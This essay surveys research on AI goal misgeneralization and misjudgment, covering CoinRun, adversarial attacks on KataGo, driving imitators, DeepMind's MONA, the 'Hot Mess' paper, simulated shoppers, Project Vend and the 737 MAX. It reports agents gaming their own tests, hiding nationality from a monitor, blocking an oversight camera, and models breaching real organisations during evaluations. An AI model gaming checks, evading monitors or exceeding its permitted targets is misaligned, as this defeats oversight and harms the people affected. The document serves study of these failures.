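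In another of their games, an agent did something close to hoarding. It earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were worthless, and with any discounting the delay would have lowered its return. This is like the office agent that picked up the goal of getting paperclips because the office had always lacked them.

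To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal or more like a fixed set of reactions. Let $\tau$ be a run of the agent in the new environment. If the agent scores badly, its failure counts as goal misgeneralization when, on average over its runs,

$$\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

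The left side is the probability of the run if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the right side is its probability if it came from a "device" $d$, which maps situations to actions without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are the observer's prior probabilities.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a run has ten steps with four possible moves each, and the agent goes right every time. If all devices are equally likely, the right side is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. If the goal "go right" has a prior of 1%, and an agent with this goal goes right 90% of the time, the left side is at least $0.01 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.0035. The left side is much larger, so an observer should conclude that the agent is pursuing some goal.

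The priors here serve the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Because the formula depends only on the agent's behavior, the mistaken imitator would probably count as a case of goal misgeneralization. It probably also fails Hubinger's test of intent alignment.

The researchers also looked inside the CoinRun agent and found that its two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which picks the moves, had learned to go right, and the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location. Anyone applying Demski's definition, which judges an agent by its internal objective, would first have to decide which part contains the objective.

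The fault was easy to correct. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. One or two mornings with a full box were likewise enough to correct the office imitator. But the variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, agents kept relying on the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

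This cure requires someone to know which coincidence in the training data to break. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal with less help, after it kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. In simple cases, it may be enough for an agent to notice that two things it had always seen together no longer occur together.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

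Go programs have shown the opposite failure. KataGo plays far better than any human, and its aim is fairly clear, because the rules define a win and the program searches for moves that lead to one. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained specifically against KataGo, that beats it with odd play. In the "cyclic" attack, KataGo fails to protect a ring-shaped group of its stones, and the opponent captures the whole group.

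More search does not solve the problem, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. A cyclic attacker that had been trained further won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which was using 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had done better against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably made attacks harder to find, but it did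 not eliminate them, even though humans can easily play the positions correctly.

This weakens one reason for dismissing the paperclip story, that an agent with superhuman skill would not get something simple wrong. KataGo is superhuman at Go and still makes a simple mistake in the game. But researchers found that mistake by training an opponent to look for it, and the paperclip agent has no opponent steering it into strange situations. KataGo's mistake also only makes it lose a game, so the experiment does not show that a gross misjudgment would lead an agent to do anything ambitious.

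### An imitator that takes an effect for a cause

Unlike KataGo, the closest laboratory counterpart to the paperclip buyer is an imitator, one that learns to copy a driver's actions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two driving imitators that learn from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The imitator that sees the light learns to brake when it is on, and drives badly. The imitator with less information watches for pedestrians and drives well.

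A hypothetical example shows why the recordings don't expose the error. Suppose the driver repeatedly brakes for 20 steps and then drives for 180 without braking. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after it ends, so it agrees with the driver on 99% of steps. On the road, an imitator following this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

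Besides the two-car illustration, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. Some imitators saw the task as usual, while others also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared as a small symbol on the screen in the video games. Both kinds learned to predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. When they took control, the ordinary imitators approached the demonstrator's score as the number of training recordings grew. Those with the extra information needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

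Another team had found the same pattern in imitators that drove in a realistic video game, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce the figures. The two imitators had the same design, except that one also saw where the car had recently been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
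| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The imitator with history predicted the recorded driver better but did worse on all three measures of driving, though the ranges for collisions are wide. A developer who chose between the two by testing them on more recordings would have picked the worse driver.

The proposed remedy is to find out which features of the scene actually cause the demonstrator's actions. The brake light is not a cause, for example, because the driver would not brake if someone switched it on by hand. Each of $n$ features may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible explanations. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of them. They then choose among the explanations either by testing which earn the most reward or by asking the demonstrator about the situations in which they disagree most. Cohen and Hutter's cautious imitator also asks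 the demonstrator because its explanations disagree, but it does so while acting rather than during training. De Haan and colleagues report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, which asks the demonstrator about whatever situations the imitator gets into.

Later researchers have also had to look for other methods. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the work grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features allow 1,024 explanations, and thirty allow more than a billion. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the imitator towards the right features using records of where people looked. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*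 (2026) still uses the brake light as the standard example.

Like the paperclip buyer, the driving imitator learned from a good demonstrator, was rewarded for the right thing, and picked up a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. The main difference is that a car that doesn't brake crashes, which makes the failure immediately obvious, whereas the paperclip buyer goes on acting effectively.

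It is also unclear whether the driving imitator has a false belief about the driver. It may just brake when a certain patch of the image is bright, the kind of tendency Shah suspected would be common in real networks. The correction test from the dispute over Hubinger's definitions doesn't help much here. Retraining the imitator on recordings with the light covered should fix it, but retraining on levels with the coin moved also fixed the CoinRun agent, whose fault the researchers classified as a wrong goal. The test can distinguish a mistaken belief from a wrong goal only if the agent's goals stay fixed while it takes in new evidence, and retraining may change both its beliefs and its goals.

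### What short-horizon training prevents

These imitators already had myopic training, since behaviour cloning scores each action only by whether it matches the demonstrator's, but they still misread the driver. Short-horizon training should help with a different problem, in which an agent acts now to set up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with their method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

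A MONA agent learns to pick the action $a$ in situation $s$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on, and the overseer must give it without seeing what actually happens. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only one whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

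MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired plan with at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary training credits a preparatory step with the reward from a later step, whereas MONA gives it only its own score.

The MONA paper states this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal chain runs from its action through that thing to its score. For an ordinary agent, such chains run through every later state and reward, but for a MONA agent they run only through the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

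In two of the three experiments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each task had two steps. In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA agents earned less reward in training, but their programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback, and the comparison covered ten runs of each.

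The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

In the second task, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Agents with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, but the monitor hardly ever penalised them because their summaries conveyed it in a form the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents did much worse. This change made no difference to MONA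 agents, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agents to conceal what they were doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that agents were rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the agents behaved in much the same way. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

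The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the intended result was one box in the hole. But an agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both in, which increased its total reward if the second box took fewer than 100 extra steps. The grid was simple enough that the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With good approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead put one box in the hole, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good performance without any cheating.

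The approval has to be a judgment made before the outcome is known. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality, even though its optimisation was still myopic. This bears on Ngo's argument that a myopic and a far-sighted agent can rank actions identically. Short-horizon training provides little protection if the approval is based on observed real-world outcomes.

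A further experiment, on agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to share out the auctions and keep prices low. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no bad behaviour for MONA to prevent.

MONA does not prevent several faults. A single action can earn undeserved reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In the programming task, an agent could cheat entirely within the second step by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look better than it is. And the agent may pursue some long-term aim that its training never encouraged, because MONA removes an incentive without ruling out the behaviour.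 To limit the damage, Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the agent could not do something unacceptable in any single one.

Training also passes the overseer's mistakes on to the agent. If the overseer wrongly thinks the office needs more paperclips, the agent will learn to buy them. An overseer who rightly disapproves of a purchase when the box is full will correct the agent's rule, but only if that situation comes up in training. An agent that misjudges people can act on the misjudgment in a single step, and nothing in MONA is designed to prevent this.

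One drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only what its overseer can see the point of, so it will miss good strategies that nobody understands, such as the AlphaGo move that baffled expert players before it helped win the game. But if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

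### Consistent and scattered errors

Whether failures will look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents may depend on how capable a system is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

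Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose three imitators face many mornings with a full box of paperclips, when the right number to buy is zero.

| What the imitator does | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
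|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys one box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys two boxes half the time, otherwise none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Buys one box half the time, otherwise returns one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The imitator in the top row could be the paperclip agent of Xu and Hubinger, which consistently misjudges people. An agent that wanted a box of paperclips every morning would have the same figures. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with industrial accidents, but a stable false belief produces bias as a wrong goal does. A car that never brakes because it is waiting for the brake light also has an error that is entirely bias. The split between bias and variance therefore doesn't match the one between intent and capability.

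They do divide bias further into two gaps, one between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. This resembles Hubinger's distinction between objective robustness and outer alignment. The first gap would include both a misjudgment of people and any wrong goal the model had picked up in training.

The experiments used models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

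Their most robust finding is that variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error on tasks where it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since long reasoning usually means the question is hard, they also compared answers to the *same* question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were considerably more scattered. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, since the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. But a system that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt and average it with others.

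Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias and made up a larger share of the error, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

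On this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They think this makes work on badly specified goals and reward hacking relatively more important.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger named RobertM objects that the paper measures incoherence as a share of a model's error, which doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by this measure, though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also reads the results on model size differently, since in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. He argues that the small networks' bias reflects a lack of ability and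 so reveals little about models with bad aims. A respondent for the paper agreed with some of this, including that the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems, and promised clearer wording. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

RobertM did not dispute the finding about length, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation for it. A short argument may support only one or two possible answers to a question, while a long one can make more answers seem plausible. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers regardless of the model. The comparison within questions doesn't rule this out.

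Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests looking for the causes of scattered errors. A model may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or know everything relevant and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, separately, giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would point to the model's values. This method is similar to the correction test for the paperclip agent and would work equally well on consistent errors. The post predicts that the two changes would fix most failures, but it does not report testing them.

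## Current systems that misjudged people or situations

The office imitator predicted a purchase on a morning when a person would have bought nothing. Language models make a similar error about real shoppers. Researchers can measure this error because online shops record what customers do, including leaving without buying.

### Predicting a shopper's next step

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang et al., 2025) used records of 31,865 Amazon visits by 3,526 people who had agreed to share them. At each step, a language model received a simplified text version of the pages the shopper had seen and a list of the shopper's actions so far. It then had to predict the next action, which could be clicking on something, typing a search or closing the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the words of any search.

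Among models that worked from instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 11.86% accuracy, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 11.69%. Training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of other visits raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 17.26%.

These figures are low partly because the test is hard. Lu and colleagues point out that people make typos and half-random clicks that even the same person might not repeat, and that the models read text where the shoppers saw photographs. The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per visit on average, often to improve a search that had gone badly. One searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card", but Claude predicted that this shopper would click on a gift card in the first set of results. In general, the models without special training rarely revised a search, used filters more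 than people do and bought things too often.

Only about 14% of the recorded visits ended in a purchase. The researchers measured how well each model predicted these purchases using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%, and the trained Qwen model scored 34%. A program that ignored the shopper and always predicted a purchase would score about 24%, assuming purchases were as common in the test visits as in the whole collection.

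In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gathered richer records from 51 Amazon shoppers. The shoppers filled in a questionnaire about their personality and habits, and a browser extension occasionally asked them why they had just done something. GPT-4.1 was the best of four models at predicting the next action, with about 22% of 902 predictions correct. The shopper gave up and left at 40 of those steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted this, while GPT-4.1 predicted it 29 times and was right only five times. Information about the shopper's personality did not improve GPT-4.1's exact predictions.

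Training on the same kind of record helps a great deal. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised a small model's accuracy on the OPeRA shoppers from 7.32% to 39.58%, and its F1 score for predicting whether a visit would end in a purchase from 41% to 79%. The description of the shopper now mattered too, since the F1 score fell to 60% without it.

However, a model can score better without understanding shoppers better. *Shop-R1* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 52,137 shopping visits, which raised its score for predicting shoppers' next steps from 0.32% to 27.72%. A model one-sixth that size also scored 27.72%, mostly by predicting that people would leave. The published figures imply that leaving made up about 27% of the test steps, so a program that always predicted it would have scored about 27%. The larger model also got most of its score from departures, predicting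 82% of them correctly but only 7% or 8% of clicks and searches.

Like the paperclip agent, the untrained models expect people to acquire more than they actually do, but their errors are much smaller. None of them predicted that a shopper would order as many gift cards as possible, and records of people who walked away were enough to reduce the error. The office imitator improved in roughly the same way after it saw a morning with a full box.

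### Too rational or too helpful

One reason for these errors may be that models overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict how people choose between gambles. Many people would take a certain £40 over a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, for instance, even though the toss is worth £50 on average. The models, particularly when they reasoned step by step, predicted that people would pick the option with the higher average payoff more often than they do.

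Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model sees what somebody chose and has to infer what that person likes. The models' answers were close to those that people give. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model can reproduce people's assumptions about each other quite well and still be wrong about how they behave. This is a problem for an imitator that fills gaps in its evidence by guessing what the demonstrator wants, because it may guess as a sensible human observer would and still predict the wrong action.

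The shopping studies only partly fit this finding. A shopper who never retypes a search and goes straight to the checkout is more efficient than most real shoppers. But Lu and colleagues suspect that the models behave this way because developers test shopping agents on whether they complete a purchase. A model that has learned to finish tasks will tend to finish the shopper's task too, even if it has no theory of human rationality.

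Other results suggest that a language model may treat people as rational until it is trained on enough of their actual choices. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a version of Llama on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost all of the experiments, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments whose story or structure had been changed.

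A newer system, *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to track a shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions. It keeps a running description of them and revises it only when the shopper learns something important. The paper's example is a discount, which one shopper sees as a bargain and another as a sign of poor quality. The system simulates what would follow each of several possible next actions, then picks one that fits both the individual and the habits of real customers. Hou and colleagues report gains of 18.0% in matching individuals and 19.6% in realism over the strongest alternatives they tested.

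This resembles the separation of goals from beliefs that would show what was wrong with the paperclip agent. But shops don't record what their customers believed, so Hou and colleagues had to use 5,000 shopping trips generated by ShopMind to train a second model that infers beliefs from behaviour. The second model improved predictions of what real people would click on, so its descriptions are useful. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to them, since quite different beliefs and desires could have led to the same clicks.

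### Customers who rarely say no

The Amazon studies can only compare clicks. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared what real and simulated customers said in response to a sales pitch. Chen used records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent eventually paid.

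Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (about to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for parents who later paid and 0.40 points higher for parents who never paid. Among the non-buyers, about 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent answered "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulated parents kept sounding interested but did not decide to buy more often than the real ones.

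Telling the model that its character may be bored or impatient, the obvious remedy, reduced the average error across all parents from +0.24 to almost zero. However, it made the simulated buyers too resistant and left the non-buyers slightly too keen. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the model still does not distinguish those who should lose interest from those who should not.

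That conclusion is too strong, because even the best possible simulator would show some gap. Suppose that several conversations are identical up to a certain point, when half the parents are about to resist, which scores 0, and half are about to show interest, which scores 2. The best possible simulator would produce each reply half the time, for an average of 1, so it would look one point too keen for the parents who go on to refuse and one point too reluctant for those who go on to buy. The model's error of +0.24 without the instruction is better evidence of a fault, since the best possible simulator would not be too keen on average.

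After a sales pitch, the real parents seemed to be considering the offer 45% of the time and the simulated ones 75% of the time. A salesperson or sales agent who practised on the simulated parents would therefore learn to pitch far too often. The study covers one service in one country, and language models did the rating, although the result held when Chen used a different company's model as the rater.

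Two other papers report the same tendency. *CustomerSim* (2026) found that simulated customers often accept recommendations that violate their own stated conditions, but can be trained to refuse them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated customers as too polite and too forthcoming with details, which creates an "easy mode" for the agents that developers test on them.

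The largest of these comparisons, *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers much more than shopping. It uses three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also follow live streams and buy things. Models had to predict whether a user would like a video, how long they would watch it, or what they would say to customer service. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of eleven models, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three people who studied the same histories averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. They did not know the users, so their score is not an upper limit.

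Real users responded positively to fewer than one in ten of the things they saw, and models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. The models also made people too similar, so that one simulated user differed from another not much more than from themselves. The variation in one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people among real users, but 0.7 times or more among simulated ones. The user's own history did help, and without it, or with somebody else's in its place, one model's predictions were close to chance.

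These results weaken the reply to the paperclip story that relied on all the times someone walked past a stationery shop. People seldom write about doing that, so a model that learns from text sees many purchases and refusals that somebody found worth mentioning, but very few occasions when nothing happened. It can read an enormous amount and still lack examples of people who bought no paperclips because they already had a full box. Sales records and browsing logs do contain such cases, which is probably one reason why training on them works.

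### A shop run by a language model

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a real shop to run, where wrong predictions could lose money, unlike in a test. For about a month in Project Vend, Claude managed a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products.

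One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Claude took the request seriously, other employees ordered metal cubes too, and Claude was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, and sold many at a loss. Buying the cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the month.

This looks like the paperclip story with a different metal, but the two differ at several points.

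| | Paperclip agent | Claude's shop |
|---|---|---|
| **What set it off** | Someone buys paperclips | Someone asks for a tungsten cube |
| **Aim** | To do what people do | To make a profit by selling what people want |
| **Main error** | It thinks people acquire paperclips for their own sake | It sells metal cubes for less than they cost |
| **Did people want the goods?** | Not in such quantities | Yes, at those prices |
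| **How far it could go** | The whole universe | One shop's cash and shelves |

Claude was partly right about its customers, since the joke turned into real demand. Its worst mistake was about costs. Unlike the agent in the thought experiment, which pursues paperclips by every possible means, Claude showed no sign of pursuing profit that way. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude too willing to agree to customers' requests. The shopping researchers give a similar explanation for simulated customers who agree too readily, though in this case it was the seller who did so.

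The discounts also serve as an informal correction test. An employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee. Claude agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. More likely, the correction didn't last, or each new customer's request outweighed it. Someone who looked only at Claude's behaviour might instead conclude that it wanted to give money away.

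The harm stayed small mainly because of limits unrelated to Claude's judgment. The shop had little money, its suppliers needed payment, and a person had to carry every cube to the shelf. The customers were friendly employees of the company running the experiment and could complain to it at once. If the same model had been ordering stock for a thousand shops, the pricing error would have been expensive, though still far from catastrophic.

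In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business, and it expanded to other cities. Claude got better tools for tracking what it had paid for its stock, and it had to look up the facts before quoting a price or a delivery date. The weeks in which the shop sold goods at a loss largely ended. A second AI agent, added as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, was much less useful. It shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses and approved most requests for lenient treatment.

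Customers could still talk the improved shopkeeper into bad ideas. One proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price set in advance, and the agents favored it until somebody told them that onion futures have been illegal in the United States since 1958. Because the model, the tools and the rules all changed, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the improvement. But the procedure is the kind of remedy that the mathematical results on asking for help support, since it makes the agent check where its guesses have been unreliable, whether or not it is uncertain.

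### Tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations ask models to break into practice targets, so the breaches alone are not a sign of an unwanted aim. The diagnosis depends on whether the models believed the targets were real.

Under DeepMind's definitions, a model made a mistake if it believed every computer within reach was part of the exercise, and was misaligned if it recognised a real organisation and continued, knowing that its developers would object. Both can be true of a single run. A model might start out mistaken, come across signs that the target is real, and carry on because it gives too much weight to finishing the task. The breaches alone do not favour any of these explanations over the others.

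A version of the correction test would separate them better. The evaluators could rebuild the situation without any outside connection, tell the model plainly that the next target belongs to a real company outside the exercise, and see whether it stops. The test would be less informative for a model that suspects every such message is also part of the exercise. Models that have been through many evaluations have some reason to suspect this, and the suspicion could make an honest mistake very hard to correct.

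Whatever the models believed, the people who set up the evaluations also made an error. They put no reliable barrier between the practice exercises and real organisations, and such a barrier would have prevented the harm under either diagnosis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The deadliest case of a machine acting on false information about its situation involved flight-control software, not AI. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle more like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

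The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

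Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019), listed nine contributing factors. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction turned out to be wrong, and partly because of them it had accepted a design that relied on a single sensor. The flight manuals did not mention the flight-control software MCAS, and a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the faulty sensor. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, in its final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash (2022), also blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The American safety board agreed about MCAS but thought the Ethiopian bureau had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the plane.

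In 2026, people working on AI safety circulated an argument that MCAS was an *aligned* system that killed people. Its designers wanted software that lowers the nose when the angle is too steep, and MCAS did that. Its only error was about the angle. By Christiano's definition, a mistake about the world does not make a system misaligned, so the crashes would prove that alignment is not enough for safety.

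One objection to the MCAS example is that MCAS was not an AI. Defenders of the example usually reply that a neural network could have done the same job, which is true but doesn't show that MCAS itself was trying to do anything. A second objection is that the relevant system is the whole aircraft, including its sensors, and nobody wanted the aircraft to do what it did. Defenders accept this, but answer that an aligned AI could also be part of a larger system that feeds it false information.

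Another objection is that MCAS did not do what its designers wanted, since they would surely have wanted it to ignore a broken sensor. Defenders reply that this confuses trying with succeeding. They say a system that always succeeds is safe, and that safety is a stronger property than alignment. Some people think the claim is true but trivial. Cars also work as their designers intended and kill people, so if every machine that works as designed counts as aligned, then aligned systems can obviously kill.

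The last objection seems the most damaging. Christiano's definition was for agents that can have the right motives and the wrong knowledge, or the reverse, and MCAS had neither motives nor knowledge in any useful sense. It compared a number with a threshold and moved the tail. An observer could describe its goal as "prevent the plane from stalling" and call the crashes errors, or as "lower the nose when this number is high" and say that it succeeded both times. Hubinger's definition has the same ambiguity. MCAS is simple enough that engineers can read every rule it follows, but they still can't determine from those rules which description is right.

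MCAS is more useful as an example of how an ordinary error becomes a disaster. Its mistake was as small as the office imitator's and came from one faulty sensor. But MCAS repeated its action within seconds, at low altitude, in an aircraft whose pilots did not know the system existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail and landed safely. So people could stop the system, but only if they worked out what was happening in time.

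The crashes also involved a misjudgment of people, made by the designers rather than the software. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within seconds. In the cockpit, pilots had to do this amid several other alarms, which Boeing had not properly taken into account. The designers used an idealised picture of pilots, similar to the one language models produce of shoppers, to decide how much checking the machine needed.

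The repair restricted what MCAS can do without improving how it judges the situation. The revised software compares the two sensors' readings and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can no longer push harder than the pilots can pull. The comparison works like the imitator that hands control to a person when its hypotheses disagree. The other two changes limit how much harm MCAS can do when both sensors are wrong.

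### What case reports leave open

Collections of cases are a poor guide to whether such errors are becoming more common as AI agents spread. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near-harms involving AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts 18 of them under robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 under AI agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warns that such groupings do not measure how often harms occur. For instance, the batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because he had decided to search the local press there. Several developments with AI agents from late July missed the cutoff.

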